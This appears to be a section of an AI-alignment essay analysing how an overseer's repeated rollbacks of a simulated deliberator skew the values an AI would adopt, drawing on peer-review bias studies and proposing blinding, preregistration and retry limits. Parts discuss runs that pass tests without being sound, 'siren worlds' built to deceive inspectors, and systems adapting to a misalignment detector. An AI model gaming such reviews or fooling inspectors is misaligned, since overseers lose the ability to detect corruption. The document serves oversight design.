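In a simple model, the deliberator's view is a position on a scale, and higher positions are more welcome to the overseer. Each decade, the view moves by a random amount drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The overseer undoes the least welcome fifth of these steps, and the deliberator repeats the decade after each rollback. Removing the bottom fifth of a bell curve raises its average by 0.35 standard deviations. After twenty decades, the view has therefore moved in the direction the overseer likes by an average of seven standard deviations of a single decade's step. Completing the twenty decades takes about 25 runs, so the overseer orders about five rollbacks.

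Without rollbacks, the view would still wander, typically by about 4.5 units in either direction, but only about 6% of deliberators would end seven or more units towards the overseer's end. The gap widens with time because random wandering grows with the square root of the number of steps, while selection adds the same amount at each step. After a hundred decades, the average reviewed deliberator has moved 35 units towards the overseer's end, and only about one unreviewed deliberator in 4,300 would move at least that far in that direction by chance.

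In this example, the overseer never returns to a snapshot more than a decade old. Returning to the beginning after each unwelcome step would give the same distribution of final views, because the steps are independent, but it would take about 430 decade-long runs instead of 25. A shallow rollback keeps whatever the deliberator had settled before the snapshot and selects among everything that happens afterwards.

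The direction of the push can also change as the deliberator's view changes. If the overseer dislikes steps away from their own opinion, rather than steps towards one end of the scale, the selection draws the deliberator towards that opinion and then keeps them near it. The deliberator would appear to have converged after long thought, even though the overseer had removed most of the steps that led elsewhere.

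### What a surviving verdict is worth

The designers wanted the deliberator's conclusion because it is evidence about what is good. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the process would have produced the same conclusion if it were false. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a coin that lands one way two-thirds of the time, and a listener who doesn't know which way. A reporter tosses it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If the reporter picked those three tosses in advance, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the reporter would have mentioned every head, the other seven tosses were tails, and the chance is 6%. The report is the same in both cases, so the listener has to know how the reporter chose what to mention.

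A surviving verdict should be analyzed the same way. Suppose that either F or U is correct, that each is equally likely at the start, and that an unreviewed deliberator finds the right one 70% of the time. A verdict of F is then 2.33 times as likely if F is correct as if U is. This is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless. After ten reviews with a return to the beginning each time, F survives 97.6% of the time when it is correct and 88.4% of the time when it isn't, so the ratio falls to 1.10. A designer who hears that the deliberator concluded F after several centuries should raise their confidence in F from 50% to only 52%.

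A surviving verdict of U, however, has a ratio of 4.9, higher than it would have had without reviews, and should raise confidence in U to 83%. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, makes a similar point about foreign policy. Following a 1985 model by Calvert, she argues that biased advisers can be useful to a leader because, when they recommend against their own bias, they give a warning that a neutral adviser couldn't.

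Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, ran a related experiment in which participants could consult one of two sources with opposite biases. An informed source reported the truth, and an uninformed source reported the answer it was biased towards, so a report that went against its source's bias had to be true. Someone who reasons correctly from probabilities does better by consulting the source that shares their leaning, unless the opposing source is sufficiently more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, participants were more likely to choose the source that shared their leaning.

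By this reasoning, a designer who already believes F could defend an overseer biased towards F, because a verdict of U would then be strong evidence. But in the example, the final verdict is U only about 7% of the time. In the other 93% of cases the designer learns almost nothing, and on average the verdict carries about a fifth of the information it would have carried without reviews. The defence also works only if somebody interprets the verdict before acting on it. An AI that adopts the deliberator's conclusion as its goal will pursue F just as hard whether the ratio is 1.10 or 2.33. The designers could correct for the bias by reweighting if they knew the acceptance rates, but they would have to estimate those rates first.

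Ten reviews lower the share of final verdicts that are right from 70% to 55%. This calculation ignores the benefit of removing corrupt verdicts. To include it, suppose that sound thinkers are right 75% of the time and that a corrupt first stretch leaves the deliberator's lean no better than a coin toss, so that accuracy without review is still 70%. A single review then raises accuracy to 73%, but ten lower it to 56%, because the first review removes most of the corrupt leans and later reviews keep favouring F.

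### Passing the test without being sound

An overseer with no opinion about F and U still selects for passing the test, because only the runs that pass survive. In the single-review example, 5.7% of the survivors are corrupt in ways the overseer couldn't see.

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong takes this to an extreme. He imagines an evil AI that is only allowed to design possible future worlds and show them to human inspectors, who can accept one. It would offer an irresistible *siren world*, which could hide terrible suffering because a whole future is far more complicated than any inspection of it. Even without the AI, he argues, a search through every possible future will come across such worlds if they are possible, and he mentions Christiano's proposal as the kind of search that inspired the idea. He also describes *marketing worlds*, which are shaped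 entirely by what impresses inspectors but needn't hide anything evil.

Armstrong advises searching less thoroughly. A thousand random worlds would hardly ever include a siren, though they might not include a good world either. Another option is to choose among the about 33 million futures that could follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions. A reader suggested taking the first world that passes inspection instead of looking for the best, and Armstrong agreed that this improved on his version.

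Rollback already works like this, since the overseer stops at the first run that passes. If one run in ten honestly passes and one in a million is a siren that looks more impressive than every other run, the first run to pass has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the siren. An overseer who instead generated ten million runs and kept the most impressive would almost certainly choose a siren. Once a run has passed, the overseer should not keep going in the hope of a better one.

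But sirens may not be that rare. One commenter on Armstrong's essay objects that a world run by an almost-friendly AI with one design mistake might look just like a siren. Such worlds could be more common than truly good ones, and settling for an acceptable world wouldn't avoid them. A deliberator could likewise accept a bad argument, explain it beautifully and remain calm and courteous without an evil designer, and such people probably aren't rare.

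Repeated reviews can make such people much more common among survivors. Suppose 1% of deliberators are corrupt in a way that always passes review, and the rest are sound and pass each review 90% of the time. An overseer with no preference among conclusions reviews them every decade for five centuries and returns to the beginning after each failure. By the end, 66% of the survivors are corrupt, because a sound deliberator has only about a 0.5% chance of passing all fifty reviews.

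Other commenters defend inspection. One argues that the things people value are closely connected, so a world that does well on education, wealth and equality will probably do well on crime without anyone asking for it, just as a car designed to be fast and efficient won't be shaped like a brick. Armstrong replies that an AI told to minimize abortions might produce a world with no conceptions, or no people, and that an AI with enough control over people can make them appear as free and happy as it likes. The commenter has the better case for ordinary runs, because nobody is designing the deliberator to deceive the overseer. Someone who remembers well, reasons clearly and describes opposing views fairly is more likely than most to be thinking well in other respects. Armstrong's reply becomes more relevant if the deliberator has learned what the overseer looks for.

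Another objection is that a run's skill at impressing inspectors is no reason to expect it to be worse than average. If seeming sound were unrelated to being sound, choosing the most convincing run would be no worse than choosing at random. This seems right, but it fails where the two compete, as when a deliberator spends a decade preparing for a review instead of thinking about what is good. A more worrying comment is that inspection could influence the inspector. Someone who looks at a random spot in a possible future might see a billboard with a persuasive argument and instructions for building a dangerous AI, and follow them. An overseer who reads a corrupt deliberator's essay before deciding whether to discard it runs a similar risk, and may apply different standards in every later review.

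### When the runs adapt to the test

The calculations so far assume that restarting draws a new run from the same distribution and that the runs don't respond to being tested. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows how much the results depend on these assumptions. Suppose a developer's methods produce an AI with the intended goals 10% of the time, and 90% of good AIs and 10% of bad ones pass a test. If the developer discards every AI that fails and tries another method at random until one passes, the final AI is good half the time. If the developer instead trains an AI to pass, and a bad AI needs only a tiny change to do so, the chance of ending up with a good AI probably stays near 10%.

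The essay also compares two people who want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, and ends up giving the money to somebody who looked up the translation.

Plain rollback resembles Alice's method. It becomes more like Bob's when information about the test reaches the deliberator, perhaps through an opening message that mentions forty previous attempts, or when the overseer rewrites that message after each failure and keeps the versions that lead to a pass. An overseer who adjusts the setting until the alarms stop is training the process to pass, even if the training is slow and unintended.

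Even without any adaptation, restarts help less when the runs share a weakness. A commenter on the essay objects that alignment ideas may mostly succeed or fail together rather than independently. Runs from one snapshot all start from the same person. Suppose a test passes 90% of sound runs and 10% of corrupt ones, and half of all runs are sound. If the runs are independent, 90% of those that pass are sound. But suppose the designers were equally likely to have chosen a steady person, whose runs are sound 95% of the time, or a fragile one, whose runs are sound 5% of the time. Half of all runs are still sound on average, but if the designers restart the person they chose until a run passes, the chance that this run is sound falls to 66%. If they chose the fragile person, it is only about a third.

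A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that a developer should train on some signs of good behaviour and hold others in reserve, and that the reserved signs determine how well the developer can measure alignment later. For rollback, this means that an overseer can't learn much about the survivors from a test that triggers restarts, since every survivor has passed it. The overseer needs other evidence to know how many of them are corrupt.

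Repairing visible drift, instead of only discarding the runs that show it, increases that need. Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, 160 drift in ways the overseer can see and 40 in ways the overseer can't. Discarding the visible cases leaves 40 corrupt runs among 840, or about 5%. Now suppose the overseer first changes the deliberator's surroundings to discourage the visible signs, and half of the 160 keep drifting but no longer show it. Alarms fall from 160 to 80, which looks like progress, but 120 corrupt runs now pass instead of 40, making up about 13% of the 920 runs kept.

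## Checking whether overseers reject unwelcome conclusions more often

The overseer who rejects 5% of sound runs with a welcome conclusion and 30% of sound runs with an unwelcome one is hypothetical. How much repeated rollback would distort a deliberator's conclusions depends on whether real overseers behave like that. Nobody has tested this on simulated deliberators, because none exist. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people judged a study's quality after learning its findings. Like an overseer, they had to decide whether a process was sound while knowing whether they liked the result.

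### The same experiment with different results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist psychology journal to referee a short article, and 67 sent back reviews. The article described a fictitious experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Psychologists were divided on this at the time, and behaviourists mostly denied it. Every referee read the same introduction and methods. For one group the results supported the behaviourist view, and for another Mahoney swapped the data and labels of two curves so that the results contradicted it. A third group saw no results.

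The article also contained an accidental mistake. It said that the experimenter had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Ratings in the table run from 0 to 6.

| What the referees saw | Rating of the methods | Recommendation on publishing | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Unwelcome results | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |

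Referees who saw no results recommended the article about as strongly as those who saw welcome ones. The difference in recommendations therefore came mainly from referees marking down unwelcome results, which corresponds to overseers raising a false alarm about a sound run. Two other groups who read ambiguous results gave even lower recommendations, 0.5 and 1.4, whichever way the article interpreted the data. A deliberator who honestly reports that a question has no clear answer may be more likely to be rolled back than one who reaches an unwelcome answer.

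The groups were small (12 referees saw the welcome results and 14 the unwelcome ones), and Mahoney inferred their opinions from the journal they reviewed for. But referees who disliked the results were better at finding the accidental mistake, which was a real fault, so dislike made them more accurate about that article. Most referees who liked the results missed it. The calculations so far have left out this effect.

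An overseer who behaved this way would favour some conclusions even without ever rejecting a sound run. Suppose again that runs reach F, the favoured conclusion, and U, the unwelcome one, equally often, and that one run in five is corrupt. Suppose also that the overseer spots the fault in 25% of corrupt F runs and 71% of corrupt U runs, and never rejects a sound run. Then 16% of the surviving F runs are corrupt, compared with 7% of the surviving U runs, and F's share rises from 50% to 53% after one review. After ten independent reviews, with a return to the beginning after each failure, F's share is 74%.

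Mahoney's referees also disagreed with one another far more than they expected. They predicted an agreement of 0.69 for their ratings of the methods, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance, but the actual figure was 0.03. So an overseer's feeling that any competent colleague would reject a run is weak evidence that colleagues would reject it.

### Which findings have held up

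Training in science doesn't remove the tendency. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found it in 297 advanced graduate students and in practising scientists on opposite sides of the dispute about extrasensory perception (ESP). According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), the scientists' study involved mailing a description of a telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. Koehler varied both the quality of the experiment and whether it found telepathy. Each side gave better ratings to experiments that agreed with it. The sceptics did so slightly more, but that difference was only marginally significant. Most people on both lists didn't reply, so those who did may have been unusually committed.

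*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes a more famous experiment, which has a mixed record. The participants were 48 students, half of them supporters of capital punishment and half opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the conduct of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and the other at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. Both groups also said that reading the two studies had strengthened their original opinions, an effect known as attitude polarization.

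Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated this procedure with 118 people online and got similar ratings of quality. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points above the other, compared with 3.1 in the original, and opponents rated it 2.8 points below, compared with 1.8. But polarization mostly disappeared under better methods. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for each side, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they received. They also report that no replication has found polarization when it compared people's opinions before and after, instead of asking them how far they had moved. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) had already concluded that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent.

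The finding that replicates is unfortunately the one that matters for rollback, because the overseer decides by judging the quality of the thinking. People can call a study poor and still let it change their minds a little. An overseer might likewise find U somewhat more plausible after reading a deliberator's case for it, but this won't prevent a rollback if the overseer has to judge only whether the thinking was sound.

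*Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) measured the effect more carefully, in four preregistered experiments with 4,010 people in total. Half the participants rated a study's methods before seeing its results and half afterwards. One experiment used a study that found capital punishment effective. Among people who rated the methods before seeing this result, ratings did not detectably differ with opinions about capital punishment. Among the rest, each extra point of support on a seven-point scale went with a rating 0.26 points higher, so the strongest supporters and strongest opponents differed by about 1.6 points out of a possible six. In another experiment, about whether warnings before upsetting material reduce anxiety, the gap was about 0.8 points. As with Mahoney's referees, the bias consisted mostly of lower ratings for studies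 with unwelcome results.

Reviewers may also favour positive results regardless of their own opinions. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 journal reviewers each received one of two versions of the same medical trial. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments, and they gave its methods lower scores. This supports Mahoney's accidental finding with a much larger sample. However, Discover Magazine's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes the effect in a later study as real but not huge, so Mahoney's large differences may not be typical.

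A deliberator's conclusion may be morally offensive as well as unexpected. In *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015) had 101 people read six invented research reports. Three supported offensive claims, such as that developmental disorders are more common in children of same-sex parents, and three supported harmless claims about diet or churchgoing. Participants rated how well conducted the research was on a five-point scale, giving the offensive reports 3.36 on average and the harmless ones 3.76. In a further experiment, paying people to be accurate didn't remove the bias.

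Colombo and colleagues tried to choose harmless and offensive claims that were similarly hard to believe, but the match was loose. In a preliminary test, the harmless claims averaged 2.4 for credibility and the offensive ones 1.65, largely because people readily believed one harmless claim, that breakfast helps to keep weight down. Ordinary disbelief may therefore account for some of the gap.

### From judging research to judging a mind

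None of these people judged anyone's sanity, but their task resembles an overseer's most closely when the overseer has to form a general impression from a long record, such as whether a deliberator weighed an objection fairly. As with judging a study's methods, the standard is vague and the overseer already knows the conclusion. The resemblance is much weaker for a memory or arithmetic test, because an overseer who dislikes a deliberator's ethics can't easily mark a correct sum as wrong.

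Overseers would also have more at stake than someone filling in a questionnaire, which might make them look harder for faults in every run or become more frightened of the conclusions they dislike. Knowing the deliberator well could also help, since an overseer who has watched two hundred years of careful thought has better evidence about that mind than a referee has about the author of one article. We can't tell from the experiments how much these differences matter.

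With some strong assumptions, we can roughly estimate the false alarms from the ratings. We assume that the overseer's impressions of sound runs follow a bell curve, with the worst 5% of F runs falling below the pass mark. We then lower the impressions of all U runs by the gap an experiment found, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical difference between one rating and the average). As in the earlier example, we assume that one run in five is corrupt and that the overseer rejects 80% of corrupt runs, whichever conclusion they reach.

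| Where the gap comes from | Size of the gap | False alarms about U | F's share after one review | F's share after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombo and colleagues, conduct of the study | 0.38 | 10% | 51% | 63% |
| Mahoney, recommendation | 0.8 | 20% | 54% | 84% |
| The invented 5% and 30% | 1.1 | 30% | 57% | 95% |

The ten-review figures again assume the worst case, in which the reviews are independent and restoration goes back to the beginning. The invented rates look somewhat too pessimistic, because the gap between them is larger than either experiment found. But even the smallest gap has a visible effect after ten reviews, though it would be very hard to notice in the record of a single one.

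### When the result is the only test of the instrument

Better judges would not entirely solve the problem, because a deliberator is an instrument for measuring something that nobody can measure any other way. The sociologist Harry Collins described the same difficulty in physics. Around 1970, Joseph Weber announced that he had used large aluminium bars to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space and time predicted by Einstein's theory. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing.

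The physicists couldn't tell which detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves strong enough to detect, and they needed a working detector to learn that. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*. He argued that experiments alone couldn't break it, and that physicists came to judge a detector partly by whether it gave the result they expected.

An overseer's reasoning can be circular in the same way. A sound deliberator is one who reaches the truth about values, but the overseer could recognize that truth only by asking a sound deliberator. Without another test, the overseer judges the answer by whether it looks right. This can happen even when the overseer is unprejudiced and careful, so choosing a fairer overseer doesn't prevent it.

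Critics of Collins, notably Allan Franklin, reply that scientists can calibrate an instrument on cases where they already know the answer. Physicists fed pulses of known energy into the bars, and the rival detectors picked them up better than Weber's did. Weber answered that his method suited real waves, which might not look like the pulses. Collins argued more generally that calibration works only if the test signal is enough like the unknown one. But physicists also found mistakes that didn't depend on what a wave looks like. For example, Weber reported simultaneous signals from two detectors, but he had mixed up the time zones, and the records were actually more than four hours apart.

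The time-zone mistake is the most encouraging part of the story for a designer of rollback, because anyone could recognize it, whatever they thought about gravitational waves. Likewise, if the record shows that a deliberator misread a crucial document or attributed an objection to the wrong side, people can agree that something went wrong whether or not they accept the conclusion.

Memory and logic questions have known answers but don't test the deliberator's moral judgement, which is harder to calibrate. A more ambitious trial would start with a volunteer who holds a moral belief that nearly everyone else now regards as a mistake, such as that a husband may beat his wife, and see whether reflection corrects it. If it didn't, that would be a good reason not to trust that deliberator on subtler questions.

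Success in these trials would show only that the deliberator can abandon a mistake the designers have already abandoned. The designers built the deliberator to find the mistakes they still make, and when it finds one, its answer will look wrong to them. Calibration can therefore break the regress for bad deliberators by ruling them out, but it gives limited help with one who passes every trial and then says something appalling.

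### Reasons to distrust a surprising conclusion

Unequal rejection may not be a fault in the overseer, though it has looked like one so far. A conclusion may itself be evidence that the reasoning behind it went wrong, just as a reading of 60°C in a comfortable living room is evidence that the thermometer is faulty, even if it looks perfect.

Koehler defends his scientists along these lines, using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Someone with good reason to believe a claim should think a study that contradicts it is more likely to contain a hidden error. Baron and Jost similarly defended people who mark down politically unwelcome studies. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even polarization is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence.

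A small example shows how well this can work for rollback. Either F or U is correct, and the overseer has good reasons for being 95% sure that it is F. One run in five is corrupt. Sound runs reach the correct answer 90% of the time, while corrupt runs reach F and U equally often. In 100 typical runs, about 10 corrupt runs and 11 sound runs end in U. The chance that a run is corrupt therefore rises from 20% to 47% if it ends in U, and falls to 13% if it ends in F.

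A new run would have only a 20% chance of being corrupt. The overseer is therefore right to restart after a U and keep an F, even though the two runs looked equally sane. This difference in treatment comes entirely from the overseer's initial confidence, or *prior*. An overseer who thought F and U equally likely would learn nothing about corruption from either conclusion and would treat them alike.

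Each run that concludes U is evidence for U as well as evidence of corruption, though, so an overseer who restarts after one shouldn't go back to being 95% sure of F. The overseer should be 81% sure of F after one U and only 48% sure after two. The chance that the latest run is corrupt is 47% for the first U, 33% for the second, and just under 20% for the third. At that point a restart no longer helps, and the overseer should accept U. An overseer who began 99.9% sure of F would have to accept U after the sixth.

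The defence is strong when the overseer rolls back the first two U runs and accepts a third. If F really is correct in 95% of such cases, this rule gives the right answer 97% of the time. Taking the first verdict gives the right answer 82% of the time, which is worse than ignoring the deliberator and choosing F. The overseer can be badly overconfident in F and still benefit from the rule, because it beats taking the first verdict as long as U is correct in fewer than 39% of such cases. However, when U is correct, the rule reaches U only 55% of the time, compared with 82% for taking the first verdict.

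Sometimes an overseer can reasonably go longer without accepting U. The calculation treats the runs as independent, but they all start from one snapshot, which might contain a hidden flaw that makes every run conclude U. If the overseer initially gives such a flaw a 5% chance, ten U verdicts in a row should raise that to 88%. More U verdicts from the same snapshot would only strengthen the suspicion, so the overseer would need to simulate a different person to find out whether U is true.

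So an overseer who keeps rejecting U is not necessarily prejudiced. But the overseer has to keep track of the rejected runs, which is easy to neglect. An overseer who considers each U in isolation will estimate a 47% chance that it is corrupt every time, restart every time, and never accept U however often it appears. Celniker makes a related objection to Baron and Jost, arguing that if people lower their opinion of evidence because it contradicts their beliefs, they can end up with mistaken beliefs that no evidence corrects.

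Celniker also separates judgements that a prior may affect from judgements that it shouldn't. A reader may reasonably doubt a surprising result, but whether the study had enough participants doesn't depend on what it found. Similarly, an overseer may say "I still suspect that something went wrong here" because of a deliberator's conclusion, but the conclusion should not affect the overseer's answer to "Did she describe the objection accurately?" Many of the ratings in these experiments concerned specific features of a study's methods, so a prior is a poor justification for letting the result affect them.

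The Bayesian defence covers beliefs about what is true, but not preferences about what should be true. *Of preferences and priors*, a paper on the same four experiments as Celniker's dissertation, reports that people's preferences and prior beliefs independently biased their ratings. An overseer may dislike U because it would condemn how they have lived, but that dislike is not evidence that the deliberator is corrupt. Preferences and beliefs are hard to separate on moral questions, since a strong feeling that a conclusion is monstrous is often the main evidence that it is false.

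If overseers stated their prior openly, others could at least argue about it. Williams complains in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi* that sceptics of ESP demand a different standard of evidence without making clear what standard would satisfy them. If an overseer wrote down "95% sure of F" before the first run, both the overseer and everyone else would know in advance which U verdict to accept.

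### Counting the same doubt twice

Even a well-founded prior causes errors if people use it at two stages. Suppose the designers share the overseer's 95% confidence in F. The first run concludes U, the overseer sensibly rolls it back, and the next run concludes F. The designers hear only that an approved deliberator concluded F. In this example, a single run is 4.6 times as likely to conclude F if F is correct as if U is, so they raise their confidence from 95% to 99%.

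In fact there was one verdict for F and one against. They cancel exactly, so the designers should still be 95% sure. But the designers used their prior twice. The overseer relied on it to reject the evidence against F, and the designers then combined that prior with the evidence that was left.

Designers who don't know how many runs the overseer discarded can still correct for the discard rule. An overseer who discards up to two U runs will end with F 99.4% of the time if F is correct and 45% of the time if U is correct. A final F is therefore only 2.2 times as likely if F is correct as if U is, and should raise the designers' confidence in F to 98%. Alternatively, the overseer could ignore the prior when judging runs, and the designers could apply it once, when they decide how much to believe the verdict.

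The deliberator began as an ordinary person with ordinary opinions, so she has probably already used the prior, even if the AI adopts her conclusion as its goal without weighing it against the prior again. If the overseer doubts U because it seems monstrous, the deliberator probably felt the same on the first day and concluded U after thinking about that feeling for years. Rolling her back for that reason counts the feeling again, after she has already weighed it against everything else. The overseer has a better reason if the doubt rests on something she didn't consider, or if there is separate evidence that she had lost the ability to weigh it.

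## Reducing the selection and auditing what remains

An overseer can count the same doubt twice without noticing, so asking overseers to try harder to be fair won't achieve much. Restricting what they can see or decide is more useful. Designers have to set up most of these restrictions before the first run, and nearly all of them either let more corruption through or require more simulated lives.

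### Fixing the rules before anyone knows the result

Some psychology journals already offer *registered reports*, for which referees assess a study's plan and the journal decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. They think a plausible reason is that registered reports suffer less from selective publication and false positives. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they are less sure of, and the sample stops in November 2018, but the gap of 52 percentage points is large enough that selection could still explain much of it.

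The equivalent for rollback is to approve a run before it starts. The overseer examines the volunteer, the setting, the tests, the list of seeds and the sequence of rollback depths, and promises to keep any run that passes the tests, whatever its conclusion.

People are also more likely to agree on rules at this stage. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of two scientists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both might accept one that works out the mass from evidence, especially if it hasn't yet produced an answer.

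The drawback is that an overseer who honors the promise must keep even a run that goes wrong in a way nobody foresaw. Designers could allow amendments to the rules, provided each one also applies to every run the overseer has already kept. For example, if an overseer discovers after an unwelcome run that deliberators shouldn't hold debates late at night, the new rule may also disqualify four welcome runs. An amendment that disqualifies only the run that prompted it should be treated with suspicion.

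### Hiding the conclusion from the judge

Fixed rules still leave some questions to judgement, such as whether a deliberator dealt fairly with an objection. In *Blind analysis*, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) report that new estimates of physical constants used to fall closer to the published values than known measurement errors could explain. Physicists were apparently more likely to confirm an accepted number than to contradict it.

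Physicists in several fields use *blind analysis* to keep their expectations from biasing their results. They work on altered data and don't know their results until the analysis is mostly finished (Stanford News, 2015). For example, a computer might add a secret number to every measurement and subtract it at the end. The physicists can still look for faults in the equipment, but they can't tell which corrections would bring them closer to the answer they expect. MacCoun and Perlmutter list motives that distort inference, including a wish to avoid publishing "odd" results. Such biases can be unconscious, they say in a passage quoted by Inside Higher Ed, so good intentions can't replace blinding.

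*Flexible Yet Fair*, an article on blinding in psychology, notes that blinding needs at least two parties, one to disguise the data and one to analyse them. For rollback, a clerk could remove the deliberator's conclusion from the record and pass the rest to a reviewer, who would write down a verdict before seeing the conclusion. Celniker's experiments suggest that this would help, since people who rated a study's methods before seeing its results showed no detectable bias.

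The difficulty is that a physicist's secret number leaves everything else looking the same, while ten years of moral argument usually reveal where the argument is heading. How well blinding works depends on what the reviewer has to judge:

- Memory tests, breaches of isolation and broken waiting periods reveal almost nothing about the conclusion, so a reviewer can judge them blind.
- A single objection and the reply to it can be cut out and mixed with exchanges from other runs, though the reviewer will then miss any fault that develops over years.
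- A reviewer who has to judge the whole course of the argument will nearly always guess how it ended.

The designers can check the blinding by asking reviewers to guess the conclusion. Partial blinding still helps. In the earlier example, the overseer rejected 5% of sound runs that reached the favoured conclusion, F, and 30% of those that reached the unwelcome one, U. If reviewers can identify U in only 40% of cases, and otherwise treat it like F, they wrongly reject 15% of sound U runs. After ten reviews, where each failure sends the run back to the beginning, F's share is 74%, compared with 95% without blinding.

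Blinding also hides useful evidence. Mahoney's referees were better at spotting a real mistake when they disliked the results, and a surprising conclusion can be a good reason to suspect a hidden error. The designers could keep some of this benefit by revealing the conclusion after the reviewer records a verdict. The reviewer could then ask for a closer investigation but couldn't change the verdict.

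Somebody should probably look at the result before an AI acts on it. In an example from Arbital, ancient Greeks build a machine to work out what they would want on reflection. If they look at the answer, they are horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat and may override it. But an undetected fault in the machine may turn their world into paperclips if they refuse to look because they think that is virtuous. Arbital's compromise is to let a volunteer look at the answer and give only a yes or no, like the Last Judge. To make sure nothing else gets out, the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the verdict is no.

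### Limiting the number of attempts

An overseer who can order twenty rollbacks can choose among up to 21 answers. Arbital warns against making a dozen attempts to define humanity's reflective wishes, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

If the rules allow at most N runs in total, no conclusion can become more than N times as likely as it would be in one run, because it has to appear in at least one of the N runs. This limit holds whatever the overseer believes and however they choose among the runs. For example, an overseer who wants a conclusion that appears in one run in a thousand has at most a 0.3% chance of getting it from three runs.

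The limit reduces a mild bias much less. In the single-review example, F ends up with 57% of the accepted results, and this share is the same under any limit if the process halts after the last failure. If the designers allow one rollback and keep the second run regardless of its outcome, F's share drops only to 55%.

A tight limit on retries from recent snapshots increases the selection, so the limit should apply mainly to returns to the beginning.

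The designers also have to decide what happens when the attempts run out. Arbital describes a sequence for a related problem, the possibility that most of humanity would on reflection want something horrible. The AI works out what everyone would want, and the project's contributors, judging as they would on reflection, can only approve or reject the result. After a rejection, the AI tries once more, leaving out whatever in people's wishes would lead them to disregard others if they had unchecked power. If that is also rejected, the AI shuts down safely. The judges are supposed to decide only whether a result is too horrible to allow, without comparing it with the next attempt. That instruction would be useful for rollback, because an overseer with nineteen attempts left will probably be fussier than one with none.

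### Making each rollback harder to order

If medical researchers test their data once, at the usual 5% standard, a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work. If they test repeatedly as patients' results come in, and stop when the drug appears to work, that chance rises because each test could give a false positive. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly it grows for several kinds of data. McPherson later showed that ten tests can raise it from 5% to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Companies make the same mistake when they compare two versions of a web page. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives a false-positive rate of 26.1% for an experimenter who tests after every observation.

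Medical researchers address the problem of repeated testing by fixing the number and timing of the tests in the protocol and requiring stronger evidence at each. In McPherson's example, a significance threshold of 1.07% at each of ten tests brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%.

False alarms accumulate faster in rollback than in a trial if each review looks at a new stretch of thinking, because successive tests in a trial share most of their data. If ten independent reviews each reject 5% of sound stretches, there is a 40% chance that they will reject a deliberator who is sound throughout at least once. Reducing that chance to 5% would require each review to reject only about 0.5% of sound stretches.

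The table applies this stricter standard, set for F, to the ten-review example. It assumes that reviewers' impressions of sound F runs, sound U runs and corrupt runs follow bell curves of equal width. The last row keeps the original standard but requires two reviewers to fail a run separately before it is rolled back. The two reviewers dislike U equally but make mistakes independently.

| Rule for ordering a rollback | Final share of F | Survivors with at least one corrupt stretch |
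|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 50% | 89% |
| One reviewer, original standard | 95% | 41% |
| One reviewer, stricter standard | 65% | 72% |
| Two reviewers must agree | 70% | 59% |

The stricter standard removes most of the selection, but each review then catches 47% of corrupt stretches instead of 80%. Requiring two reviewers to agree is a compromise, provided they don't share blind spots.

A deliberation with no fixed end needs another rule, because a constant false-alarm rate will eventually flag nearly everyone. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) explores rules for an unlimited number of tests, with the permitted error shrinking geometrically from one test to the next. The first review might have a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and each later review half the rate of the one before, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The method also requires a significant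 result to recur before anyone acts on it, and this works without assumptions about how the tests are related.

Halving the allowance for false alarms at each review is a poor fit for a deliberator. The tenth review could raise a false alarm in only about one in 20,000 sound runs, so it would detect only the most blatant corruption, even though the deliberator has had the most time to go wrong by then. Shrinking the allowance more slowly, or saving part of it for the end, would work better.

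### Keeping a record and letting some flagged runs continue

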